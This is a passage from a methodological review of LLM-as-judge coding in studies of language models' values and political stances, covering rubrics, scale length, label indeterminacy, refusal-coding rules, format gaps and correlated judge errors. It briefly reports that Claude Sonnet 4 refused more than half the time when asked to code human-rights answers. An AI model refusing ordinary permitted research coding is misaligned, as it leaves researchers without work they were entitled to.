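For four of the five judges, adding a reference answer changed more scores than any other change to the rubric. Unlike a new label, a reference answer gives the judge relevant information, so the changed scores aren't necessarily errors. Agreement with human scores was among the highest when the reference answer had a score of 5. But when it had a score of 1 to 4, DeepSeek-V3 and the two Qwen judges tended to give responses that same score.

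Codebooks for values often include sample answers, and a single sample could bias coding towards its own category in the same way. Li and colleagues began their study after adding one example of a 4-point response to a rubric for financial advice and seeing the scores of unrelated responses shift. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, reference points at both ends of the scale reduced position bias, so one-sided examples may be more of a problem than examples in general.

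### Yes-or-no questions and longer scales

Researchers also have to choose how many points the scale has. A short scale hides small differences between answers, while a long one requires distinctions that the judge may not make consistently.

Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, had 12 judges rate pairs of responses to 5,000 prompts, one response at a time. GPT-4 had already identified the better response in each pair. On a scale from 1 to 5, Llama 3 70B gave the better response a higher score in 50.1% of pairs, the same score in 42.5% and a lower score in 7.4%. On a scale from 1 to 10, the figures were 61.2%, 27.1% and 11.7%. The longer scale broke many ties, mostly in favor of the better response, but it also gave the worse response the higher score more often.

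Ties were common because the judges gave most responses high scores. A value study would have the same problem if a judge rated nearly every polite answer as somewhat supportive of benevolence. Target models could then get similar scores even if their answers differed.

Girrbach and colleagues also asked a model whether a response was good and used the probability of "yes" as the score. These scores ranked the two responses in a pair about as well as the ten-point scale did, or better, but they matched graded ratings poorly because most were close to 0 or 1. A yes-or-no question may therefore suit a study of whether a value is present, but not a study of how strongly an answer supports it.

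*Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026) compares yes-or-no judging with ratings on a 1-to-5 Likert scale. Professional scriptwriters wrote dialogues, language models wrote alternative versions of individual turns, and five people rated how similar each version was to the original in content. LLM judges assessed the same turns. The table shows how closely their verdicts correlated with the human ratings on the scriptwriters' dialogues and two other datasets.

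| Judge's format | Scripted dialogues | LLM Arena | Topical-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.57 |
| Yes or no, with explanation | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| 1 to 5 | 0.26 | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| 1 to 5, with explanation | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0.34 |

Yes-or-no judging did better than numerical scoring on two datasets and worse on the third. Asking for an explanation greatly reduced the correlation for yes-or-no judging on those two datasets, although many researchers request explanations hoping for more careful verdicts. The comparison between formats is rough because Subasic and colleagues used different correlation measures for the two.

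Agreement rates can exaggerate the advantage of yes-or-no judging. On turns where all five people gave the same rating, the yes-or-no judge agreed with them 93% of the time, compared with 63% for the five-point judge. But a judge choosing at random would agree 50% of the time with two options and 20% of the time with five.

Two-point scales can also be very sensitive to the order of the options. Xu and colleagues repeated their position test with scales of two, three, five and nine points. For five of the six judges, the bias was weakest with three or five points. With two options, their measure of bias equals the change in an option's share when it moves from one position to the other. This change averaged 17 percentage points for Gemma-3-27B and 3.5 for GPT-OSS-20B. With the same 17-point effect, a value study could code 30% of answers as appealing to tradition when "yes" is in one position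 and 47% when it is in the other.

Few comparable experiments vary a codebook of values. Kostina and colleagues coded the same interviews for Schwartz's values under several prompts, but mainly to see whether the variation in codes matched disagreement among experts. A test closer to Xu and colleagues' would recode the same answers from several target models after reordering Schwartz's ten values or replacing their definitions with equally valid ones.

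### Answers that fit more than one category

Reordering a list matters most when several categories fit an answer. Such answers are also a problem for the usual check on a judge, which compares each code with a single gold label even when more than one label is reasonable. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* distinguishes two reasons an answer can have several reasonable labels. A task is ambiguous if it doesn't give enough context to settle what the writer meant, and vague if it relies on a poorly defined concept, such as "stereotype".

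Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, studied what happens when raters must choose one label anyway. The mathematical details come from an earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025). The model starts with the set of labels that each rater would accept after careful reading. Raters sometimes overlook an acceptable label or accept a wrong one, which an error matrix, E, describes. A forced-choice matrix, F, then gives the probability that a rater who accepts several labels will choose each of them. If θ lists the share of raters who hold each set of labels, the distribution of the labels that researchers see is

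observed labels = F × E × θ.

Take the answer "Legal euthanasia respects people's choices but could put pressure on vulnerable patients. With strict safeguards, it may be justified." A reader could reasonably code this as "support" for legal euthanasia or as "neither". Suppose 20% of readers accept only "support", 20% accept only "neither" and 60% accept both, so θ is (0.2, 0.2, 0.6).

Suppose also that readers who accept both labels overlook "neither" 10% of the time and overlook "support" another 10% of the time, while the other readers make no mistakes. Multiplying by E reduces the group that accepts both from 60% to 48% and raises each of the other groups from 20% to 26%.

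The readers must now choose one label. People who still accept both labels choose "support" 25% of the time, perhaps because they reserve it for firm statements. An LLM judge accepts the same labels as people do and makes the same mistakes, but when it accepts both, it chooses "support" 75% of the time.

| Labels accepted | Share before mistakes | Share after mistakes | People who code "support" | Judge's "support" codes |
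|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only "support" | 20% | 26% | 26% | 26% |
| Only "neither" | 20% | 26% | 0% | 0% |
| Both | 60% | 48% | 12% | 36% |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 38% | 62% |

Most people code the answer as "neither", so that becomes the gold label. The judge usually codes it as "support", which is scored as an error, even though the judge and the people accept both labels and differ only in how they choose between them.

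Researchers can't detect this from the observed labels. The same 38% would appear if 38% of people accepted only "support", the rest accepted only "neither", and nobody made a mistake. The readers would then really disagree about the answer, whereas in the table most of them agree that it fits both labels. Guerdan and colleagues prove that, even without mistakes, researchers can recover the sets from single choices only if the list has an option for every acceptable set. Here that would mean adding a third option, such as "could be either support or neither".

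### The toxicity experiment

The earlier version of the paper applies this model to Civil Comments, a collection of online comments that people had rated for toxicity. The available data combined "not toxic" and "hard to say" in a single category, so the researchers didn't know what share of the raters in that category would also have accepted "toxic". They repeated the analysis with different assumptions about this share.

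A comment counted as toxic if at least half of its raters would accept that label. Raising the assumed share from 0 to 5% doubled the estimated proportion of toxic comments. A small change can have such a large effect because each comment is classed as either toxic or not, so comments just below the cutoff all change category together.

The assumption also affected which of five judges looked best. Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed most with the majority label throughout. It also came closest to people's decisions about which comments to filter out when the assumed share was 20% or less, but at 30% Mistral Small came closer. Estimates of this share from the judges' own ratings ranged from 4% to 44%. The researchers had no direct measurement of it for people, so the experiment can't establish which judge is best, but it shows that the choice can depend on this share.

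The final version covers 11 rating tasks and nine commercial language models. In the worst case, judges selected by the usual comparison with single labels performed 31% worse than judges selected using sets of acceptable labels.

Guerdan and colleagues recommend letting raters mark every label they consider reasonable. In the euthanasia example, 74% of readers would mark "support" and 74% would mark "neither", so the ratings would show that both labels fit. Simulations in the earlier version suggest that listing every acceptable set could also save work, since one rating per item with a complete list selected judges about as good as those selected with three ratings per item and an incomplete list.

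Accepting any label in the set as correct would be too lenient for a value study, though. A judge could code every such answer as "support" without making an error under this rule, but a target model that often hedges would then look strongly in favour of euthanasia. The researcher needs to reflect the ambiguity in the target model's score.

Suppose 40 of a model's 100 answers can only be coded as support, 20 can only be coded as opposition, and the other 40 could be coded as support or "neither". The share of support minus the share of opposition is 0.20 if all the ambiguous answers count as "neither", and 0.60 if they all count as support. Reporting this range shows how much the result depends on coding choices the codebook leaves open.

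### Rules for refusals and mixed answers

Many studies settle these choices with a fixed rule, which makes coding more consistent but can determine the result. Refusals are the hardest case because they have no place on a scale from opposition to support. A judge that must return a number may score a refusal at the midpoint, although declining to answer is different from weighing both sides. It may also score the refusal as opposition. In Zhang and colleagues' example about deleted files, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's refusal to give instructions received the lowest possible score for "experience sharing".

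Whether a refusal is evidence about the target model's values depends on the question. Refusing to help a user with surveillance is evidence about how the model treats privacy in practice, but refusing to give an opinion on surveillance may show only that the model avoids political topics.

An invented example with two target models shows how much the coding rules matter. Each model gives 100 answers about whether a government should be allowed to track people in an emergency shelter.

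| Type of answer | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Clear support | 50 | 40 |
| Clear opposition | 20 | 5 |
| Mixed, leaning towards support | 5 | 15 |
| Mixed, leaning towards opposition | 5 | 35 |
| Refusal | 20 | 5 |

Support counts as +1 and opposition as −1. The score is the average over all the answers that the rule keeps.

| Coding rule | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed answers and refusals count as 0 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
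| Mixed answers count as 0, refusals are dropped | 0.38 | 0.37 |
| Mixed answers and refusals are dropped | 0.43 | 0.78 |
| Mixed answers count as 0, refusals count as opposition | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Mixed answers count by their lean, refusals count as 0 | 0.30 | 0.15 |

Model B looks far more supportive of tracking than Model A if the researcher keeps only clear answers, but only half as supportive if the coder must record which way a mixed answer leans. The judge makes no mistakes under either rubric. The results differ because most of Model B's mixed answers lean towards opposition, so dropping them removes the best evidence of reservations in its answers.

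Von der Heyde and colleagues told their judges to make a best guess in difficult cases, which works much like the rule that counts each mixed answer toward the side it leans to. An instruction to choose "neutral" when in doubt would have the opposite effect. Either instruction would change the results much more for a target model that often hedges than for one that rarely does.

Researchers can avoid committing to one rule during coding by giving refusals their own code and recording both that an answer is mixed and which way it leans. They can then calculate all five scores in the table from the same set of answers. If the coder has already merged refusals and mixed answers into "neither", they can calculate only the scores that treat the two alike. Refusals are often easy to identify, as Vishnubhotla and colleagues found for requests involving overt harm. The lean of a mixed answer is harder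 to code, so it needs its own check against human labels.

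## The same questions asked in both formats

Studies that use the same questions in both formats measure the combined effect of format and coding, and their results conflict. *GYROval* cites one study in which models' choices among fixed options looked close to random after the researchers adjusted for the options' order and labels, another in which cultural leanings were stronger without fixed options, and a third that found little difference between formats. To judge how much of a gap between formats comes from coding, researchers need to know how often the coder is wrong and whether its errors shift the results in the same direction as the gap.

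### Reversals on the Political Compass

In 2024, Röttger and colleagues compared multiple-choice and open-ended formats using the Political Compass Test, which has 62 propositions such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". They tested GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B, both since superseded. The multiple-choice version offered four options from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" and used ten wordings of the question. The open-ended version used ten requests for an opinion in different settings, such as a blog post or a podcast. GPT-4 then coded each text as agreement, disagreement or neither.

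On 19 propositions, GPT-3.5 mostly agreed under multiple choice and mostly disagreed when writing freely. Mistral did the same on 23. Neither model did the reverse on any proposition.

Coding error can't plausibly account for this. Suppose Mistral had agreed with those 23 propositions in both formats. At least six of the ten free-text answers to each proposition would then have expressed agreement. To record a majority for disagreement, GPT-4 would have had to miscode at least two of those six, or a third of them, and a larger share if more than six answers agreed. In the researchers' check of 200 answers, 32 of which expressed agreement, GPT-4 made only one error.

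The gap must therefore come mostly from how the models responded, but it may have little to do with politics. Language models may tend to agree with statements when they have to pick an option, which survey researchers call acquiescence, or these two models may have tended to disagree when answering in free text. Röttger and colleagues report that free-text answers were generally more right-wing on economics and more libertarian on social questions. But every reversal went from agreement to disagreement, so a reversal on a left-wing proposition counted as a move to the right. A general tendency to disagree could look like a political shift, depending on how the test words its propositions.

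### Answers without a required stance

The open-ended prompts had required a clear stance. In another experiment in the same study, ten models were given the propositions and the four options but no instruction to choose one. Four of the models never gave a valid answer, meaning a reply that picked a single option, and even the most compliant model gave no valid answer for about a quarter of the propositions.

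The researchers read 100 of the invalid replies. Of these, 63 contained arguments for both sides, 22 contained arguments for one side, and 6 were refusals to answer. Almost all 100 included a statement that the model could not hold opinions.

These replies were also harder to code. Two researchers disagreed about the type of 18 of the 100 replies, compared with 5 of the 200 answers to prompts that demanded a stance. Fleiss' kappa was 0.66 for the invalid replies and 0.93 for the others. The two tasks used different categories, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the near-perfect agreement in the main experiment wouldn't hold for ordinary conversation. Demanding a stance makes coding more reliable by discouraging the balanced answers that open questions are supposed to allow.

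### Consistency when the coder must pick a side

Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, reached a more favourable conclusion about models' consistency. Their questions covered more than 300 topics, from euthanasia to Thanksgiving, in four languages. For multiple choice, they recorded the probabilities that a model assigned to the options. For the open version, they asked the model for arguments about the question, then used Llama 3 to classify which answer the passage leaned towards, given the question. In most of the analysis, the only labels available were support and opposition.

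Moore and colleagues measured how far apart the two sets of answers were, on a scale where 0 means identical and about 0.46 means a complete reversal. Large models were relatively consistent across the two formats. When models answered freely, they were usually somewhat less consistent across related questions on one topic. The largest difference was for a Japanese model from Stability AI, which was 57% more consistent under multiple choice. Llama 2 was more consistent when it answered freely.

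The evidence on coding is weaker than in the Political Compass study. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus also coded the passages, and the median Fleiss' kappa for the three coders was about 0.7. Moore and colleagues caution that all three coders are language models and may miss the same features of a text. Random coding errors would make the formats look less consistent than they are, so correcting them would strengthen the conclusion.

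Coding errors could also make Llama 3's answers look more consistent across the two formats than they were. A request for arguments invites a passage that covers both sides, but Llama 3 normally had to code each passage as support or opposition, including some it had written itself. If Llama 3 fell back on its usual answer to the question whenever the arguments were balanced, its two scores would match even though the passage took no side. Moore and colleagues did not test for this. Röttger and colleagues avoided this problem because GPT-4 coded other models' answers and could return "neither".

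The two studies also differ in ways unrelated to coding. Moore and colleagues used mostly larger models and asked questions instead of presenting statements. They also averaged distances over many topics, and that average can be good even if there are reversals on some topics.

### Gaps that a coding rule can produce

In some newer studies, the coding rule could produce part of the gap between the two formats. Merzlyakova, Padó and Weeber (2026), in *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, gave three small models 360 questions about short scenes involving a man and a woman, such as which of two pupils is bad at maths. The closed version offered the man, the woman and "unknown" as answers. In the open version, Qwen2.5-32B sorted the free text into the same three categories. Mistral 7B was the most biased of the three models in the closed format and the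 least biased in the open one.

Qwen coded refusals, noncommittal answers, remarks about missing information and irrelevant replies all as "unknown". For scenes that don't settle the question, the bias score is

bias = (stereotyped answers − counter-stereotyped answers) / all answers.

Suppose a target model gives 100 answers, of which 30 follow the stereotype, 10 go against it and 60 are "unknown". Its score is 0.20. If half of the answers in each of the first two groups also hedge ("probably the girl, though the text doesn't say"), and the coder files these as "unknown", the score falls to 0.10. A model that hedges only in free text would appear less biased in that format even if its choices were the same in both.

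Merzlyakova and colleagues acknowledge that overcautious coding may have lowered the open-ended scores. They argue that Mistral's change of rank is not just a measurement artefact, because it is larger than the effects of reordering the options or asking for reasoning. However, neither of those comparisons tests a different coder, and the researchers checked Qwen's codes only by inspecting random samples, without reporting an error rate. These checks therefore don't show whether coding explains a small or a large part of the gap.

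The rule for combining judges' ratings can have a similar effect. *AuAu* (2026), a benchmark of authoritarian attitudes, uses the same statements in closed and open form. Human annotators found it unclear exactly where some free-text answers fell on the scale, so the benchmark uses only the direction of each answer. Three LLM judges, developed in different parts of the world, rate each text, and an answer counts as authoritarian only if all three agree that it is. This limits the influence of any one judge's cultural bias, but it also makes the open format stricter. If each judge recognizes 90% of authoritarian answers and their misses are independent, all three recognize only 73%. A model that gives 40% authoritarian answers in both formats would then score 40% in the closed format and 29% in the open one, assuming no false positives.

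*DelegationBench* (2026) tests when AI agents ask permission before acting. Ten models chose among four possible decisions in 48 scenarios, and also answered in free text without seeing the options. Two LLM coders agreed on one of the four decisions for 1,095 of 1,309 answers (84%). For the other 16%, the coders chose different labels or at least one found that none of the decisions fitted. How researchers treat those answers could easily produce a gap of a few percentage points between the formats. Another 130 answers could not be coded, but all came from one Qwen model, so leaving them out affects only that model's score.

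The benchmark also has closed versions that reorder or reword the four options. Researchers can use these to check whether removing the options changes the decisions more than rewording them does.

In Samway and colleagues' human rights study, the size of the gap between formats depended heavily on which model was tested. Llama 3.3 70B's answers on the five-point scale differed from its coded free text in every language, while two Qwen models gave similar answers in both formats. GPT-4.1 coded all the free text, so coding alone would explain this pattern only if GPT-4.1 miscoded Llama's answers more than Qwen's.

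The human check doesn't rule this out. Only 4 of 100 answers had a human rating two or more points away from the judge's, but a one-point bias against one model could be substantial on a five-point scale. Samway and colleagues do not report the check separately for each model. The choice of judge also determined whether they could code the answers. They first tried Claude Sonnet 4, which refused more than half the time under the same prompt.

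### Political answers from ten models

In *Framing the Narrative*, Olivia Macmillan-Scott and colleagues reported results for each judge separately, which allows a more direct comparison of format gaps and coding error. They asked ten models about ten political topics in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia, using a question set called POLI-SHIFT. They mainly wanted to test whether a question's wording pulls answers towards one political side. One treatment changed only the terminology, for example from "undocumented migrants" to "illegal immigrants". The other used opposing premises, such as that immigrants pay their way or that they push down wages.

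Models answered on a five-point scale in the closed format and in at most 50 words in the open one. Gemma 3 27B, Command A and Llama 4 Scout each scored every free-text answer on the same five-point scale, with the answer's source model and treatment hidden. Each answer's final score was the median of the three.

For the seven open-weight models, scores in the two formats correlated at 0.58 and fell on the same side of the political scale in 70.6% of cases. In the human check, three people rated 200 of these models' answers. Their median rating correlated at 0.85 with the median judge rating, and the two medians fell on the same side of the scale for 80.5% of the answers.

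These figures allow a rough estimate of how much coding error contributes. If the human ratings are correct and the judges' errors have nothing to do with the multiple-choice scores, then

observed correlation = true correlation × 0.85.

The true correlation would be about 0.68, and coding error would lower it to 0.58. Most of the gap between 0.58 and a perfect correlation would therefore not come from coding error.

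The result for political sides is different. Let *a* be the share of cases in which a correctly coded free-text answer would fall on the same side as the multiple-choice answer, and let *m* be the chance that a coding error creates a match between answers that really differ. Then

0.706 = 0.805 × *a* + *m* × (1 − *a*).

Since *m* must be between 0 and 0.195, *a* is between 0.84 and 0.88. Answers in the two formats would really fall on opposite sides of the midpoint in 12% to 16% of cases, rather than the observed 29%, so coding error would account for about half of the apparent disagreement. A small error can move an answer across the midpoint but has little effect on a correlation.

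Both calculations probably overstate the judges' errors, because the human ratings contain errors too. Pairs of human raters placed answers on the same side only 75.9% of the time. Some of the remaining disagreement also comes from variation between runs rather than from the format. When the researchers repeated the same premise prompts five times, Qwen 3.6 27B gave answers on both sides of the midpoint for about 17% of them in each format.

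No such estimate is possible for the three closed models, Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, because the human check did not include their answers. The judges also agreed less about these models' answers.

| Agreement between pairs of judges | Open-weight models | Closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.70 to 0.79 | 0.44 to 0.62 |
| Within one point | 85% to 90% | 70% to 79% |
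| Same category (for, neutral or against) | 70% to 78% | 40% to 58% |

A narrow range of answers can't fully explain the low correlations for the closed models. Correlations would be low even with small coding errors if nearly all the answers were close to neutral, but the judges were also more often two or more points apart. For these models, a difference in average stance between formats could come largely from how the judges coded the answers.

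Bruns (2025), in *Experiences in Using LLMs to Code Open-Ended Survey Responses*, describes a conference talk by Paul Pressmann about a study in which about 2,000 people answered both open and closed questions on polarizing topics. Their closed answers correlated substantially with the stances LLMs coded from their free text. GPT-5-mini was the best coder overall across the four topics, but Mistral and Gemini did better on climate change. Coding error can therefore vary by topic even within one study, and so can its contribution to any gap between the formats.

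### Results that changed with the judge

The main finding of *Framing the Narrative* did not depend on which judge scored the answers. For each model and treatment, the researchers subtracted the average score under one side's wording from the average under the other's. This gave 20 framing effects in free text, or 60 when each judge scored the answers alone. All 60 were statistically significant and positive, meaning that answers moved towards the side the wording favoured. The single-judge estimates differed from the panel's by 0.09 points on average.

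Changing the terminology had a larger average effect under multiple choice for nine of the ten models, while changing the premise had a larger average effect in free text for eight of the ten. These counts are the same in the published estimates from each single judge.

The rate of reversals was much less stable. A reversal occurs when changing only the terminology moves a model's answer from one side of the midpoint to the other.

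| Format and scoring | Seven open-weight models | Three closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 24.0% | 7.3% |
| Free text, median of three judges | 9.8% | 1.2% |
| Free text, Gemma 3 27B alone | 8.4% | 1.2% |
| Free text, Command A alone | 7.8% | 0.6% |
| Free text, Llama 4 Scout alone | 20.5% | 11.3% |

With the panel's scores, reversals in the open-weight models are more than twice as common under multiple choice as in free text. With Llama 4 Scout as the only judge, they are nearly as common in one format as in the other. For the closed models, reversals are more common under multiple choice when Command A is the judge, but more common in free text when Llama 4 Scout is, so whether free text appears to make these models more or less stable depends on the judge.

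Random mistakes by Llama 4 Scout are unlikely to explain its high rate, because they would produce reversals in both directions. Across all ten models, it recorded reversals in the expected direction in 17.7% of pairs and in the opposite direction in only 1.0%. It may be less likely than the other judges to score an answer as neutral, so the same change in the text moves its score across the midpoint more often.

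The choice of scoring model could also change the rankings. Among the closed models, GPT-6 Luna was the most sensitive to terminology when Gemma scored the answers, with an effect of 0.53 compared with 0.13 for Claude Haiku 5.5. When Command A scored them, Haiku was the most sensitive, with an effect of 0.33 compared with 0.26 for Luna.

### Why a contrast can survive a biased coder

Suppose a coder adds the same bias, *b*, to every score it gives one target model's free text. If *s* is the stance that the text really expresses, the measured framing effect is

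(*s* under one wording + *b*) − (*s* under the other wording + *b*).

The bias cancels regardless of its size, but it remains in an average level, which contains *b* once, and in a comparison of two target models if the coder's bias differs between them. It also remains in a comparison of formats, because multiple-choice answers don't pass through the coder.

In the following invented example, two models take the same positions in both formats. On a scale from 1 to 5, the coder scores Model A correctly but Model B half a point too low, perhaps by mistaking hedging for opposition.

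| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True stance, favourable wording | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| True stance, unfavourable wording | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Coded stance, favourable wording | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| Coded stance, unfavourable wording | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Coded framing effect | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Reversal recorded | No | Yes |
| Apparent format gap | 0 | −0.5 |

The framing effect is correct for both models. But Model B wrongly ranks below Model A, shows an apparent reversal that never happened, and appears less supportive in free text than in multiple choice.

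Real coders don't always shift every score by the same amount. A coder that avoids the ends of the scale would shrink the framing effect without changing its sign, much as equal error rates shrink the difference between two target models. The direction of an effect is therefore more reliable than its size, and a ranking of models by effect size is less reliable than either.

A contrast between conditions can also be misleading if the coder's bias differs between them. The judges in *Framing the Narrative* weren't told which terminology a question had used, but answers often repeat the question's words. A judge that treated "illegal immigrants" as a sign of opposition to immigration would score answers containing that term lower than answers that recommended the same policy without it. This would create an apparent framing effect in the expected direction. All three judges might share this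 bias, so their agreement doesn't rule it out. Researchers could test for it by swapping the terms in finished answers and having the judges score both versions.

### Different formats, different tasks

Some format gaps arise because the two versions don't ask quite the same thing. In *Framing the Narrative*, the terminology questions were closely matched across formats, and models sensitive to terminology in one format tended to be sensitive in the other. The rank correlation across the ten models, calculated from the published effects, is about 0.8. For premises it is about −0.6, so models whose answers shifted most under multiple choice tended to shift least in free text. Qwen 3.6 27B had the largest premise effect under multiple choice but the second smallest in free text. Mistral Large ranked seventh under multiple choice and first in free text.

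The choice of judge doesn't explain this change of order, because in free text Mistral's premise effect was at least one point larger than Qwen's under every judge.

A better explanation is that the tasks differed. In free text, the model answered a question that contained the premise. Under multiple choice, it rated its agreement with separate statements from each side, and the researchers reversed the scores for one side so that high numbers meant the same political direction throughout. A model that gives 4 out of 5 both to a statement in favour of immigration and to a statement against it therefore scores 4 and 2. It appears to have moved two points, although it may agree with most statements or accept both claims. The open-weight models agreed with both sides in 19.9% of the combinations of topic and country, and these combinations contributed 38.0% of the total premise effect. Part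 of the multiple-choice result may therefore be acquiescence, a method effect that can occur without a coder.

Researchers can avoid differences between prompts by collecting both kinds of answer in the same reply. In *BiAxisBias* (2026), eight models each gave 1,000 replies containing a forced selection and a free-text rationale, and three judges coded the stance of the rationale. Because both answers come from the same prompt and the same random sample, any disagreement between the selection and the coded stance must be either a coding error or a real difference between the model's choice and its explanation. However, a model that has to choose an option will probably write a rationale that supports it, so this design reveals less about what the model would write if it saw no options.

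## Whether LLM judges share a bias that people do not

Adding LLM judges helps only with mistakes they don't share. When all of them misread an answer in the same way, their agreement makes the wrong code look reliable.

*PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) found a likely case of bias shared by LLM judges. Three judges scored how strongly models' answers in political role-play expressed ten traits, such as egalitarianism and deference to authority, and the study combined these scores into a scale from −100 (right) to +100 (left). It chose judges whose own answers differed politically, with Grok-4.1 furthest right, GPT-4.1-mini furthest left and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in between. The judges still agreed closely, with weighted kappas of 0.84 to 0.91. Yet an answer written to be balanced averaged +15.5, left of the scale's midpoint, with a standard deviation of only 1.6.

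Seven of the eight target models averaged between +25 and +39, but subtracting this offset puts them only 9 to 23 points to the left of the balanced answer. Grok, which looked nearly neutral at −8, is 23 points to the right of it. One control answer is weak evidence for moving the zero point, and the offset may come from the rubric rather than the judges. The rubric seems to count "nuanced pragmatism" as a liberal trait, and almost any balanced answer will show it. In either case, the high kappas did not reveal the offset.

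### How often judges make the same mistakes

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine LLM judges from seven model families label 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. This task resembles three-way stance coding. The gold label was the majority choice of 100 people. All nine judges were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas fewer than one such pair would be expected if their errors were independent. When the judges were unanimous, they were right only 90.9% of the time.

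The effective number of independent judges is

effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r),

where k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, it is 2.18. The corresponding figure for people was 5.79, so people's errors overlapped much less. However, the gold labels favour people in this comparison, because any misreading that most people share becomes the correct answer.

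The judges' shared errors also leaned toward "contradiction". All nine wrongly chose that label in 51% of the errors they made together, although it made up only 16.5% of the gold labels. A panel with this tendency could code an answer as opposition when most readers would call it neutral.

More accurate LLM judges can make more correlated errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 picked the better of two answers about 92% of the time. Their errors correlated at 0.56, so the three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Five small open-weight judges were right only 66% of the time, but their errors correlated at 0.20. Using models from different providers made little difference. The average correlation was 0.42 between leading models from different providers and 0.40 between Gemini models.

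### Self-reports, judges and people

A shared bias can also make separate tests seem to confirm each other. Suppose target models describe themselves on a questionnaire and LLM judges rate their free text. If training has given the target models and the judges a similar idea of how a good assistant sounds, a model that describes itself in those terms may also write in a style that the judges rate highly. The two scores would then correlate even if people saw little of the trait in the models' answers. In a trait-method matrix, this correlation would look like convergent validity.

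For *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) collected the data needed to look for this pattern. The questionnaire had 300 items about model behaviour, such as "I provide more context and background than the user explicitly asked for", and each of 25 models answered every item 30 times. A statistical analysis of 240 of the items produced five traits: responsiveness (adapting to users and engaging with them), deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. These are behavioural traits rather than value categories, so they don't show, for example, whether a model puts privacy above security.

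The 25 models also answered 20 everyday requests five times each, giving 2,500 texts. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rated the texts on the five traits, but none of them rated texts from its own developer's models. A group of 151 people rated 300 of the texts. The table shows correlations across the models, and the last column gives the reliability of the human ratings.

| Trait | Self-report and people | Self-report and judges | People and judges | Reliability |
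|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.31 |
| Average | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.51 | |

People and LLM judges agreed moderately well on average, but self-reports hardly correlated with either set of ratings. The exception relevant to shared bias was responsiveness, for which self-reports correlated with the judges' ratings at 0.53 but only weakly with people's. Anyone who checked the questionnaire against LLM judges alone would have concluded that it measured responsiveness fairly well. Length, formatting and exclamation marks don't explain the correlation with the judges, which rose to 0.67 after Contreras controlled for them. But the pattern is clear only for responsiveness. For verbosity, self-reports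 were closer to the human ratings than to the judges'.

The difference between 0.53 and 0.18 is statistically significant before correction for testing five traits (p = 0.04), but not after. It could also arise without any shared bias. Each model's human score is based on a median of 37 ratings, while the judges rated all 100 of its texts. Having fewer ratings makes the human scores noisier, which weakens their correlation with other measures, including self-reports.

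### The single-common-factor test

Contreras therefore used another test, which asks whether one underlying trait could explain all three correlations. Suppose self-reports, judges' ratings and human ratings reflect this trait with strengths *a*, *b* and *c*, each between 0 and 1, and have nothing else in common. Their correlations are then

self-report and judges = *ab*
people and judges = *bc*
self-report and people = *ac*.

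The product of the first two correlations is *b*² × *ac*, where *ac* is the correlation between self-reports and people. Since *b*² cannot exceed 1, *ac* must be at least as large as this product. For responsiveness, the product is about 0.32, but the observed correlation between self-reports and people is 0.18. A correlation below the product would suggest that judges and self-reports share something that human ratings lack.

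Noise in the human ratings can't create a shortfall on average, because it shrinks *ac* and *bc* by the same proportion, but chance variation between samples of models can. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.36 to +0.07, so a single common factor remains possible. The interval is wide because the test combines three correlations, and with only 25 models, the interval around each one extends about 0.35 to 0.45 in either direction. If the shortfall stayed at 0.14 and the interval narrowed with the square root of the number of models, it would take roughly 60 models to exclude zero. The 25 models also come from only 17 developers, so they provide less independent evidence than 25 unrelated models would.

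An earlier version of the analysis rejected a single common factor. Contreras then found that the scores combined items pointing in opposite directions without reverse-scoring any of them. Contreras corrected this and now calls the result suggestive.

### Length

The judges' verbosity ratings correlated at 0.87 with the number of words a model wrote, compared with 0.44 for the human ratings. Much of this gap may be due to noise in the human ratings rather than a difference in how people and judges treat length. The human ratings had a reliability of 0.31, so they could correlate with word count at no more than about 0.56 (the square root of 0.31). Dividing 0.44 by 0.56 gives a corrected correlation of 0.79, much closer to the judges' 0.87.

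Scores that follow word count aren't always wrong either. Contreras defines verbosity as unsolicited elaboration, such as preambles and disclaimers, so a long answer should not score high on verbosity if the question needs a long answer. A value score also should not rise just because an answer is longer. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) tested this kind of error directly by adding harmless padding to texts. Its measure of verbosity bias fell from 0.547 for a small Qwen3 judge to about 0.13 for MiniMax, so better judges had less bias but still had some.

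### Severity and halo

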